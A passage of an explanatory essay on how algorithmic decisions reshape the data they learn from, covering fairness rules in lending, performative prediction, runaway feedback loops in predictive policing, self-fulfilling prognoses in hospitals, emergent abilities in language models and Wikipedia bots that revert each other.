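These experiments still cover only one round. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) studies several rounds and proposes a different rule, which limits the gap between the groups' average scores. It concludes that the trade-off between utility and equity is "largely an artifact of the short horizon". *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates repeated lending to people with scores from 1 to 10 and presents the results as an illustration that rules based only on present conditions fail to secure long-term fairness. *Algorithmic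 Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), a simulation on synthetic data, suggests that lenders may need to recalibrate fairness rules periodically.

Requiring equal selection rates can harm a group in one setting and help it in another. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes Hu and Chen's model of a labour market with temporary and permanent markets. Hu and Chen propose equal hiring rates in the temporary market, and Liu and colleagues report that this provably leads to an equitable equilibrium in the permanent one.

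Most of this evidence comes from theory and simulation, so it cannot show how often real fairness rules backfire. It does support the second premise, because whether a rule helps depends on how people's prospects change after a decision. The bank's records may not contain this information. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so it has the least evidence about the applicants it would approve only under a new fairness rule.

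### When a measure improves and people do worse

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The usual explanation is that people game the measure. If a hospital rewards short waiting times, for example, staff may delay adding patients to the waiting list.

A measure can also fail without anyone gaming it. Valdrighi and colleagues test an extreme case in which defaulting lowers a borrower's credit score by 150 points and nothing can raise it. The bank aims for accuracy, so refusing someone who would have repaid counts as much as lending to someone who defaults. As the bank gives more weight to fairness, it accepts more Black applicants who are more likely to default than to repay. Many default, and their scores drop. When they apply again, the bank refuses them. Its accuracy improves because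 its borrowers have become worse off, which makes more of its refusals correct.

Before release, high accuracy meant the bank was good at predicting who would repay, but afterwards it partly reflected the damage the bank's own loans had done. A loss measure that counted only the results of actual loans did not improve in the same experiment, so a better choice of measure would have avoided this particular mistake.

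Fairness measures can fail in the same way. One common measure counts the applicants a bank refused who would have repaid. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, if refusal damages people's prospects more than default does, a bank can score better on this measure by becoming stricter. The people it refuses become less likely to repay, so fewer of them count as wrongly refused. The problem gets worse if developers retrain a model on records that its own decisions have altered.

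### Conflicting meanings of "fair"

The two-group example also shows why people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about fairness. Suppose again that refusal leaves a score unchanged, and that the bank follows each rule in the most profitable way.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Repayers approved in A | Repayers approved in B | Change in A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
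| Same cut-off for everyone | 20% | 60% | 31% | 73% | +10.5 |
| Same approval rate | 60% | 60% | 66% | 73% | −4.5 |
| Same share of repayers approved | about 69% | 60% | 73% | 73% | about −8 |

Each policy satisfies its own rule and breaks the other two. The bank could equalise both approval rates and the share of repayers approved by accepting 39% of each group, but it would have to turn away 210 of B's strongest applicants while lending to weaker ones in A. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on a similar conflict between equal error rates and *calibration*, which requires a score to mean the same chance of repayment in every group. They also found settings where equal approval rates harm a group and equality of opportunity helps it, and others where the reverse happens.

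This conflict is weaker support for the argument than it may seem. A designer cannot satisfy everyone, but she can still choose one rule, defend it and keep it for ten years. Fixing the rule in advance becomes a problem only if the right choice changes in ways she could not have specified.

Autili and colleagues give the example of a drone that monitors the environment. How much disturbance to wildlife people find acceptable depends on the season, the place and the views of the local community. A designer can write a rule for the season, such as requiring the drone to keep 200 metres from nests between March and July. It is harder to handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule, such as a new community event under the flight path or a change in what residents will tolerate.

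### What remains of the conclusion

Some limits hold however much a system adapts. For example, a bank can cap interest rates with a separate program that checks every offer before it reaches a customer. Whatever the lending model learns, no customer gets an offer above the cap as long as the model cannot alter or bypass that program. The same approach can keep a drone below a legal altitude limit if its altimeter works.

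Some prohibitions depend very little on context. A bank must not forge a customer's signature, and a hospital's software must not sell patients' records to blackmailers. It is hard to imagine a change in circumstances or local opinion that would make either acceptable. Not every prohibition is this clear. For example, people can accept the rule "Do not deceive customers" and still disagree about what an advertisement may omit.

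These examples all restrict what a system does. Designers can fix many such requirements in advance and sometimes guarantee them. The original conclusion is much stronger for requirements about outcomes, such as "lending must not leave the protected group worse off". Designers can write this requirement before release, but they cannot verify at that stage that the system will meet it without assuming how borrowers will respond. Conventional software with a fixed rule has the same difficulty if people adapt to the rule.

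One response is to include delayed effects in the requirement itself. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes an algorithm that uses data on how a model's decisions later affected each person to look for the most accurate model whose delayed effects stay within set limits. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that a bank that wants to help a disadvantaged group could maximise the group's average score while limiting the bank's loss of profit. They add that this approach depends on an accurate model of outcomes.

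Both proposals are better than checking approval rates alone, but they need information about what happens after decisions. A bank may have that information if a similar model has already run for several years. Even then, the guarantee depends on borrowers responding to the new model roughly as they did to the old one.

### Requirements about how to revise requirements

Autili and colleagues propose that engineers specify *ethical meta-requirements* instead of specifying all of a system's ethical behaviour at design time. These requirements cover how the system acquires, represents, updates and enforces ethical preferences while in use, including how it takes in feedback and how it detects that two people's preferences conflict.

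The system revises preferences only within fixed limits. Autili and colleagues take this division between limits and preferences from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who distinguishes *hard ethics* from *soft ethics*. They use hard ethics to mean the constraints set by law, regulation and safety requirements, and soft ethics to mean the choices that remain open once a system meets them.

The drone's hard limits are aviation safety rules and airspace restrictions. Within them, it has to balance data quality against battery use, privacy and disturbance to wildlife. More frequent flights produce better data but may intrude on residents or frighten animals. People may expect more privacy near a housing estate than in a nature reserve, and conservation priorities can change during the year. The drone would detect such conflicts and look for a compromise through negotiation among operators, affected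 communities and others. It might then change its flight path or collect less detailed data. It would record the preferences, limits and circumstances behind the change for auditors to inspect.

Autili and colleagues did not build or test this drone. They write that their paper "does not propose a concrete solution", and they plan simulations, case studies and user studies. They also leave open how software could negotiate over values that have no common unit, since most methods for automated negotiation deal with prices or resources.

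The hard limits come from legislators, regulators and safety rules, so the drone's operator cannot choose its own. But somebody still has to decide which concerns are hard limits and which are open to negotiation. In the example, privacy trade-offs are negotiable. A resident may believe she has a right not to have her garden filmed and object to bargaining over it at all. An operator that wants more data has an interest in keeping privacy negotiable.

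It is also unclear who would take part. Autili and colleagues recognise that who participates and how they are represented affect the legitimacy of the result, and they ask how people affected only indirectly by the system could take part without making adaptation too slow. The residents of Leonia were indirectly affected when navigation apps sent commuters past their houses. A negotiation between only the apps' makers and users might have produced a compromise that suited both groups but still filled the side streets with traffic.

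The same argument applies to meta-requirements, because engineers write them in advance too. Suppose the drone must avoid streets where many residents complain. At first, complaints may be a good sign of where people mind it most. Once residents learn that complaining works, those on the best-organised street complain most, and the drone spends its time over neighbours who are less organised or do not know they can complain. Autili and colleagues anticipate this danger and ask how a system can learn from feedback without enabling manipulation. A procedure for revising preferences is still better than a fixed preference if someone outside the procedure can notice when this happens and correct it.

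### Ethics assurance arguments

Safety engineers have a more established way to justify releasing a system. They write an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system will be acceptably safe in a particular setting. The method spread partly in response to accidents. After the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, a public inquiry led the British offshore industry to formally adopt safety cases.

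*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from safety to ethics. It provides a template for arguing that using a specific system in a specific setting is ethically acceptable, which the paper defines to mean that nobody affected could reasonably object. The argument has to show that the system benefits the people it affects, causes them no unjustified harm, respects their autonomy, and distributes its benefits, remaining risks and constraints on autonomy equitably. Transparency supports all four claims. The paper illustrates the template with a hypothetical robo-taxi service in a city centre.

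The test of reasonable objection makes it harder to use a good average to hide an unfair distribution of risk. If a robo-taxi service reduced accidents overall but increased the risk to wheelchair users at crossings, those users could reasonably object despite the overall improvement. Porter and colleagues also want the people affected by a system to help build and validate the argument.

Autili and colleagues want software to do part of the ethical reasoning while it runs. Porter and colleagues say their template should support human deliberation and is not a process for a computer to automate. Human deliberation makes it easier to see who made a judgement and to challenge them, but it is slow, and a drone may have to choose a new route within seconds.

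An assurance case also rests on assumptions about how people will use the system. The method requires whoever writes the case to state these assumptions so that others can check them later. In the lending example, the case would have to state that refusal leaves credit scores unchanged, or that it lowers them by 50 points. If the bank found that this claim was false, it would know which part of the argument had failed. A requirement of equal approval rates alone would not reveal the error, because the bank can continue to meet it while the group's scores fall.

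The two approaches are compatible. Autili and colleagues do not want to replace design-time analysis, and one open question they list is what assurance cases auditors would need for systems that revise their own ethical preferences. An assurance case for the drone could include arguments that its hard limits will hold and that its procedure for revising preferences is fair, without predicting every compromise the drone will reach. Before the first flight, it would be easier to show that the limits will hold than that the procedure is fair. Showing fairness would also require evidence from the communities under the flight path.

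## Predictions that change outcomes in policing and healthcare

If a bank predicts that a borrower will default and charges her more interest, she has more to repay and is more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues use this example in *Performative Prediction* (2020), and call a prediction performative if it changes the distribution of the outcomes it predicts. This creates a feedback loop when developers train the next model on those outcomes. The lending rules in the previous section changed people's prospects over one round of loans, but police forces and hospitals may retrain their models many times.

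### When retraining settles

Most machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with *D*(θ), the distribution of people's features and outcomes when decisions follow a model with parameters θ. Retraining then works like this:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)} \, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

Developers deploy a model, collect the cases it helps to produce, and retrain by choosing the model with the smallest average error on those cases. A model is *performatively stable* if this retraining returns the same model.

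Suppose a bank predicts the default rate for a group of borrowers and charges them more interest when the predicted rate is higher. The default rate would be 10% if the prediction had no effect, but each predicted percentage point adds half a point to the actual rate. The bank predicts 10% and observes 15%. It retrains, predicts 15% and observes 17.5%. After the next retraining it observes 18.75%, and the rate eventually levels out at 20%. If each predicted point added 1.2 points instead, the bank would observe 22% after predicting 10%, then 36.4%, and the rate would keep rising until nearly everyone defaulted.

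Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The *smoothness* β limits how sharply the slope of the error can change when the data or the parameters change. The *strong convexity* γ is the error curve's minimum curvature. When γ is high, the curve is a steep bowl and a shift in the data moves its lowest point only a little, so the next model stays close to the current one.

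Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so the models converge if this number is below 1. The bank example uses squared error, for which β and γ are equal, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. With ε at 0.5, each round halves the remaining distance from 20%.

Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever. A navigation app might do the same if every road it listed as empty immediately filled with traffic.

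Later work extends the idea to more realistic learners. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) models the data as responding to a network's predictions instead of its parameters. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a model updated after every batch also converges to stability if its total extra loss over the best fixed model grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

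A stable model can still have bad effects. The bank's final forecast of 20% is exactly right, but twice as many people default as would have done without it. Choosing the model with the lowest error on the data it produces doesn't solve this problem. Perdomo and colleagues show how the two kinds of model differ, using a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads for one type of coin, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The model with the lowest error predicts 83%, which raises the true rate to 77%. This prediction is too high, but the model's average error is lower because an outcome closer to certainty is easier to predict. If heads meant defaulting on a loan, the bank would have reduced its average error by causing more people to default.

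The two models are close together when the data respond weakly to predictions, but retraining can meet the condition for convergence and still produce a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst available model when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

The theory also assumes that *D* never changes, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data. This assumption failed for the radiologists described earlier, who read scans less carefully after a year of good results. Their model was locked, but the service missed different cancers in the second year. In a complex adaptive system, a model that has settled may therefore need retraining once people have changed how they respond to it.

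### Two districts with nearly equal crime

*Predictive policing* uses past crime records to decide where officers patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes *reported incidents*, which residents tell the police about, from *discovered incidents*, which officers record because they are present. A district without patrols can still have reported incidents but no discovered ones.

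Their simplest model has one officer, two districts and an urn. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded incident in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day the force draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching district. If she discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of that colour. The model assumes, in the police's favour, that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. Even so, if the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100% in the long run.

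A variant with monthly updates shows how this happens. Suppose a force makes 1,000 patrols a month. It splits them evenly between the districts in the first month, then divides them each month in proportion to the crimes its officers discovered the month before.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes discovered in A | Crimes discovered in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
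| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 4 | 429 | 571 | 43 | 63 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |

Ensign and colleagues want each district to receive patrols in proportion to its crime. The split in month 2 meets that standard exactly. But B then has more discoveries partly because it has more patrols, and each month the force mistakenly counts those discoveries as evidence of more crime.

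The speed depends on how long the force keeps its records. In the simplest model, the urn never loses a ball, so old records always count. If the force in the example started with 100 recorded incidents in each district and never dropped a record, B would get about 54% of patrols in month 11, compared with 72% when only the previous month counts. Two nearly equal districts could therefore still be far from the extreme result after several years. But real systems tend to drop old records. PredPol, a commercial product that treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks, was trained on the previous 180 days in the paper's simulations.

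The urn model fails in another way when crime is equal in both districts. Each district's share of patrols then settles at a random level that, on average, equals its share of the incidents recorded at the start. If earlier policing left A with three times as many records as B, A's expected share of patrols stays at three quarters, and new data will not correct this.

Ensign and colleagues tested the urn model with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. One district began with 609 incidents on record and another with 379, and estimates of drug use implied 3.69 incidents a day in the first and 2.82 in the second. Allocating patrols in proportion to those daily rates would send 56.7% of officers to the first district. When the model was updated only with incidents that patrols discovered, it converged over 1,000 simulated days to sending every officer there. The researchers also simulated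 a year of PredPol 300 times. Its allocations varied widely between runs and did not converge to the correct shares.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop. If these reports are accurate and account for half of the data, the paper's formula assigns 53.6% of patrols to district B in the two-district example, close to the correct share of 52.4%. Runaway feedback is therefore a bigger danger for offences such as drug use, which officers mostly have to discover themselves, than for burglary, which victims usually report. Ensign and colleagues suspect that even this result is too favourable, because it assumes that where police patrol does not affect what residents report.

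### Correcting the records

The proposed correction is to discard discovered incidents more often in places where the police were more likely to be. Suppose B gets 900 of the 1,000 patrols and A gets 100, and officers discover 99 crimes in B and 10 in A. The force keeps each record from B with a probability of 10% and each record from A with a probability of 90%. This leaves about 9.9 records from B and 9 from A, which matches the true crime ratio of 11 to 10. A force can do this without access to the vendor's code, because the correction only filters the input data. In the simulations, the corrected versions of the urn and PredPol moved towards the right allocation.

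The force in this example discards about 90 of its 109 records. It could instead keep them all and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts. Neither method helps once a district gets no patrols, because police then discover no incidents there.

The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate. If officers in B stop twice as many people on each patrol, they will discover more offences there even when residents of the two districts behave identically. Filtering by the number of patrols would leave this bias in place. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime data are skewed by area and type of crime, and that their solution might not work without this assumption about discovery rates.

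The evidence for runaway feedback in this research comes from mathematics and simulation. The Oakland data and the PredPol code came from Lum and Isaac, who in 2016 used a synthetic population of drug users, based on public health data, to model what would happen if the city adopted the software. Neither study followed a real police force before and after it started using the software. The urn model also leaves out deterrence, although Perdomo and colleagues note that sending police to predicted locations may deter crime there. If extra patrols in B prevented enough offences, discoveries would stop rising and the loop would weaken or reverse. The models therefore give a strong reason not to train on discovered crime without correction, but they cannot show how much feedback has distorted any city's patrols.

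If the loop does occur, it is wrong because it burdens people unequally. In month 25, B has 10% more crime than A but nearly ten times as many patrols. Someone who carries drugs in B is far more likely to get a criminal record than someone who does the same in A. People in A have a complaint too, because they get less protection than their share of crime justifies.

### A prognosis that confirms itself

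A prediction can also confirm itself without any retraining. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it decides to treat only those with the longest expected survival. A model trained on past records correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients it helps most.

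Suppose the centre used to give radiotherapy to all of its 100 patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 80% survive six months with or without treatment. In the fast group, treatment raises six-month survival from 20% to 40%. The model predicts an 80% chance of surviving six months for the slow group and 40% for the fast group, and the centre now treats only patients whose predicted chance is above 50%.

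| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 50 slow-growing cases | 40 (treated) | 40 (treated) |
| Survivors among 50 fast-growing cases | 20 (treated) | 10 (untreated) |
| All survivors | 60 | 50 |
| Correct predictions | 70 | 80 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.80 |

A prediction counts as correct here if a patient with a predicted chance of survival above 50% survives or one with a lower chance dies. The *AUC*, a common measure of how well a model separates two groups, is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The share of correct predictions and the AUC both rise because ten more patients die, all of them in the group with the lower predicted chance of survival. A hospital that monitored only these two measures would conclude that the model had improved.

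Checking the model's *calibration*, or how closely its predicted chances match actual rates, would show that something had changed, because the model gave the fast group a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment has no effect, so a model that stays perfectly calibrated is useless for choosing treatments.

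Retraining on the new records, the usual response to poor calibration, would hide the problem. The model would predict 20% survival for the fast group, the centre would still withhold treatment, and 20% would survive. The model would then be calibrated and performatively stable, but ten more patients in every hundred would die within six months than under the old policy.

A good model can instead look inaccurate because doctors act on its warnings. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes software that warns of a dangerous drop in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients a 60% risk, and doctors prevent half of the 60 expected cases by giving fluids and a steroid early. Only 30 patients then have the drop, so the software seems to overstate the risk by a factor of two, and the hospital might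 withdraw it even though its warnings helped prevent the other 30 cases.

A rise in AUC can therefore mean harm or benefit. In the radiotherapy case it means harm, because everyone used to get a helpful treatment, and doctors using the model stopped giving it to people with a poor prognosis. If nobody had been treated before, and doctors used the model to start treating people with a good prognosis, a rise would mean that those people were doing even better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out each combination, but only for a model that uses one yes-or-no feature, a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, and a mix of patients that stays the same. Their numerical experiments in that setting produced harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, sometimes without extreme treatment effects.

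The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, but doctors do use prognosis to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite scores for small cell lung cancer that are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook aggressive treatment their doctors expect to be futile. This can be good medicine, since futile treatment adds suffering. But a poor outlook with treatment doesn't prove that the treatment is useless. In the radiotherapy example, 40% survival looked like a reason to stop, although it was twice the rate without radiotherapy.

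Retraining can make such a judgement even harder to reverse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that decides who may receive ECMO, a scarce treatment that uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital requires at least 10%. Those patients go without ECMO and die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save some such patients, the hospital's records will contain no cases that show this.

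A patient in the fast-growing group is wronged when she is denied a treatment that would have helped her, and the records then make the decision look right. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, argues that a self-fulfilling prophecy can be problematic even when it changes only how the predicted outcome comes about. For example, a patient may die because doctors withdrew treatment, when he would otherwise have died of his illness a few days later. His death then seems to confirm the prognosis, but nobody can use it to learn whether the prognosis was right.

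### Clinical models that degrade one another

Hospitals often use several models at once, and each can alter the records that the others depend on. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, using 130,000 critical care admissions. The scenarios covered two large institutions, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care.

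ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports results from three scenarios. A model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, after researchers deployed it and retrained it once. A new mortality model built after a kidney model had been in use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both models ran together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

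Suppose a high level of lactate in the blood is a sign that a patient may die. A model flags a patient with high lactate, doctors act quickly, and she survives. Her record now pairs high lactate with survival. After enough such cases, a retrained model treats high lactate as less dangerous, although this is true only when doctors respond to it. Preventing kidney injury has the same effect on a mortality model, because some patients who would have died of its complications now live.

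The resulting wrong is a hidden error that harms future patients because the model learned from earlier patients' successful treatment, though no one has made an obvious mistake. Vaid and colleagues warn of false alarms, unnecessary tests and higher costs. If doctors learn to ignore the alarms, patients can also come to harm when an alarm is correct.

These losses come from a simulation, so their size depends on its assumptions about how care responds to predictions. Retraining also isn't always harmful. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and followed its performance from 2018 to 2023. The original model had an average AUC of 0.875, and retraining every six months raised this to 0.893. Performance fell mainly between 2020 and 2022. Retraining makes sense when the world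 changes for reasons unrelated to the model, as it did during the pandemic. It is riskier when the model caused the change, and a fall in accuracy alone is not enough to tell which happened.

There is still little evidence from models in actual use. Balcarcel and colleagues write that few intensive care models have improved outcomes that matter to patients. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* (2026) notes that most studies of models for predicting deaths in intensive care still focus on the algorithm's performance rather than what happens to patients. An earlier exception, *Using artificial intelligence to predict adverse outcomes in emergency department patients* (2023), compared patients with dangerously high blood sugar whose doctors used a model with similar patients whose doctors did not. It found no significant difference in deaths or admissions to intensive care,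 but called for larger studies. A null result like this doesn't rule out the loops, since benefits to some patients could offset harm to others.

### Hospitals as complex adaptive systems

In 2010, well before the current wave of AI, Sittig and Singh proposed a model for studying health information technology in what they called "complex adaptive healthcare systems". Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026) cite this model in their viewpoint article *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, which treats healthcare as a "complex adaptive enterprise". They attribute problems such as preventable harm and unequal access to failures of coordination, information flow and feedback across the system, not to isolated failures of individuals.

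Payne and colleagues take the theorem in their title from Charles Friedman, who claimed in 2009 that a person working with an information resource does better than the same person without it. They propose that a whole health system that keeps improving how people and AI work together will outperform either alone. Clinicians' decisions would become data for improving the models, which would then support later decisions. They recognise that models can drift, amplify bias or lead staff to rely on them too much, and they expect continuous monitoring and recalibration to help.

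Vaid's simulation gives reason to doubt that more feedback alone will help. The simulated hospitals learned from their own records, and their models got worse. The records lacked the information to distinguish a patient who was never in danger from one whom the staff had saved. A learning health system would also need to record what each model predicted, whether the doctor saw the prediction and how the doctor responded. Balcarcel and colleagues support continuous updating too, but they warn that frequent updates can introduce new biases and that there is little guidance on how to do it well.

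Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, applies accident research to hospital AI. He conducted 40 interviews between 2019 and 2021 with 35 people who worked on AI in English healthcare, about half of them in regulation or national governance. He analysed the interviews with a framework he had developed from a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. One of its categories, *hazard masking*, covers technical features that accidentally hide a danger, as the rising AUC does in the radiotherapy example. Another, *learning lag*, occurs when an organisation's activities advance faster than it can learn from them. Interviews like these can identify risks that a test of the software would miss, but they cannot show how often those risks lead to harm.

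The concept of a complex adaptive system seems most useful here when it points to a measurable interaction. A clear example is two models that each pass their own tests but make each other less accurate, which happens only when they share patients. The radiotherapy example needs less theory, because a statistician could predict the harm from one model, one treatment rule and the effect of treatment in each group. The concept becomes more relevant once doctors change what they consider futile, other hospitals copy the policy, and developers retrain models on the results.

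### What the checks can show and what they cost

Randomisation is the most direct way to separate a model's effect on the world from its accuracy. A police force could send some patrols to randomly chosen districts. With 300 such patrols in each of the two districts in the earlier example, officers would discover about 30 crimes in A and 33 in B, enough to show that B does not have nine times as much crime as A. A conventional test would need about 15,000 patrols in each district to have an 80% chance of detecting that B has slightly more crime.

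Random patrols burden the people they reach. Officers sent to a quiet street only to collect better data may stop or search residents. But the alternative is to keep sending officers to B because of records that the force itself distorted. Random patrols would be easier to defend if officers followed the same rules for stopping people as on any other patrol.

In healthcare, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend *cluster-randomised trials*, which give some caregivers or hospitals access to a model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. Such a trial would reveal the harm done by the radiotherapy policy, since about 60% of patients would survive for six months without the model and 50% with it. A conventional trial would need roughly 400 patients in each group to detect that difference reliably, and a cluster-randomised trial would need more if patients in the same hospital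 resembled one another. With 400 patients in each group, about 40 more people would die in the group with the model, unless the trial stopped early. If the model were beneficial, patients in the comparison group would miss the benefit.

Balcarcel and colleagues add that trials can be expensive and take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Still, introducing the model everywhere at once exposes more patients to the same risk and leaves no comparison group. A trial is easiest to justify when doctors do not know whether the model helps, which is often the case when the only evidence is its accuracy.

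Held-out data help only if the model had no influence on them. A test set from before deployment covers patients who received the old treatment, so it would miss the harm from the new radiotherapy policy. In a test set from after deployment, that harm would make the model look better. A hospital could instead hide the predictions from the doctors of a small, randomly chosen group of patients and retrain the model on those patients' records. These patients would lose any benefit the model offers, so the group should be no larger than necessary. Hiding a warning that doctors already know saves lives would be hard to justify.

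*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier AI decisions influenced, much like the correction for police records. This avoids experimenting on anyone but leaves less data to learn from. It would not help the transplant patients whom the hospital never offers ECMO, just as reweighting cannot help with a district that has no patrols. The paper also suggests learning from patients who received treatment despite a poor prediction, but doctors may have treated those patients because they looked stronger than their records implied, which would make the treatment seem more effective than it is.

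An outcome audit compares how patients fare before and after a model is introduced, preferably group by group. In the radiotherapy example, an audit of survival among patients with fast-growing tumours would show a fall from 40% to 20%, while an audit of accuracy would show an improvement. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European medical regulators for focusing their monitoring guidance mostly on predictive performance. The EU's rule on feedback loops, described earlier, would not cover this case either, because it applies to systems that keep learning and the radiotherapy model can cause harm without being updated.

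Audits are less reliable than trials because survival can change for other reasons. It might fall because sicker patients arrived, or rise because of a new drug, hiding the harm. Audits also require more information about patients. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals track everyone whose care a prediction has affected. This creates another sensitive record, and a note that a patient had a poor predicted chance of survival could influence the next doctor who reads it.

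## Emergent behaviour in defence and among AI agents

In the simulated hospitals, two models that had each passed their own tests made each other less accurate. Complexity theorists would call that result emergent because it arises from interaction, but writers on AI also use the word in two other ways. Developers of language models call an ability emergent if it appears only in larger models. People also call behaviour emergent when it surprises the system's developers, as with emergent misalignment.

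These claims need different evidence. To show that interaction causes a behaviour, an investigator can separate the parts and check whether the behaviour stops. To show that an ability appears with scale, she has to compare models of different sizes. To show that a behaviour was surprising, she only has to show that somebody expected something else, though a better-informed observer might have expected it.

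### Abilities that appear as models grow

Small language models failed almost completely at tasks such as multiplication, while models above a certain size succeeded. If abilities appear this suddenly, developers cannot predict what a larger model will be able to do. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

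Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it passes with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves steadily from 50% to 70% still seems to do very badly on this test, while one that improves from 80% to 95% seems to get better suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that sudden improvements in the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models looked gradual when they counted how many digits were wrong. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, one of which was all-or-nothing.

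The jump can still matter. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, so the bank cares about the all-or-nothing score. The objection mainly helps with forecasting, because developers who track accuracy digit by digit could predict the jump.

Later work suggests that scoring does not explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models performed at chance until their training error fell below a threshold, even with continuous scores. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points to "grokking", in which a model's error on new examples falls rapidly long after its error on the training examples has levelled off. The paper describes such transitions as still poorly understood, even in a single system.

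This dispute is about the effects of training a bigger model. Even a locked model may behave in new ways when it exchanges messages with other software.

### Wikipedia's editing bots

The best-known study of conflict between well-meant programs is *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016). It examines Wikipedia, where volunteers run approved programs, or *bots*, for routine work such as repairing links. The study counted *reverts*, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. Over those ten years, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, compared with an average of 3 for humans.

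That comparison is misleading by itself, because bots make far more edits than people. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that reverts make up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'. They were struck by how pairs of bots undid each other's work back and forth, typically about a month apart and sometimes for years. The researchers thought this probably happened because the volunteers who ran the bots had no formal way to coordinate with each other. One of them drew a much wider lesson in the World Economic Forum's *Forget about 'killer robots'*, writing that unpredictability increases exponentially as a system gains members, and applied it to driverless cars and autonomous weapons.

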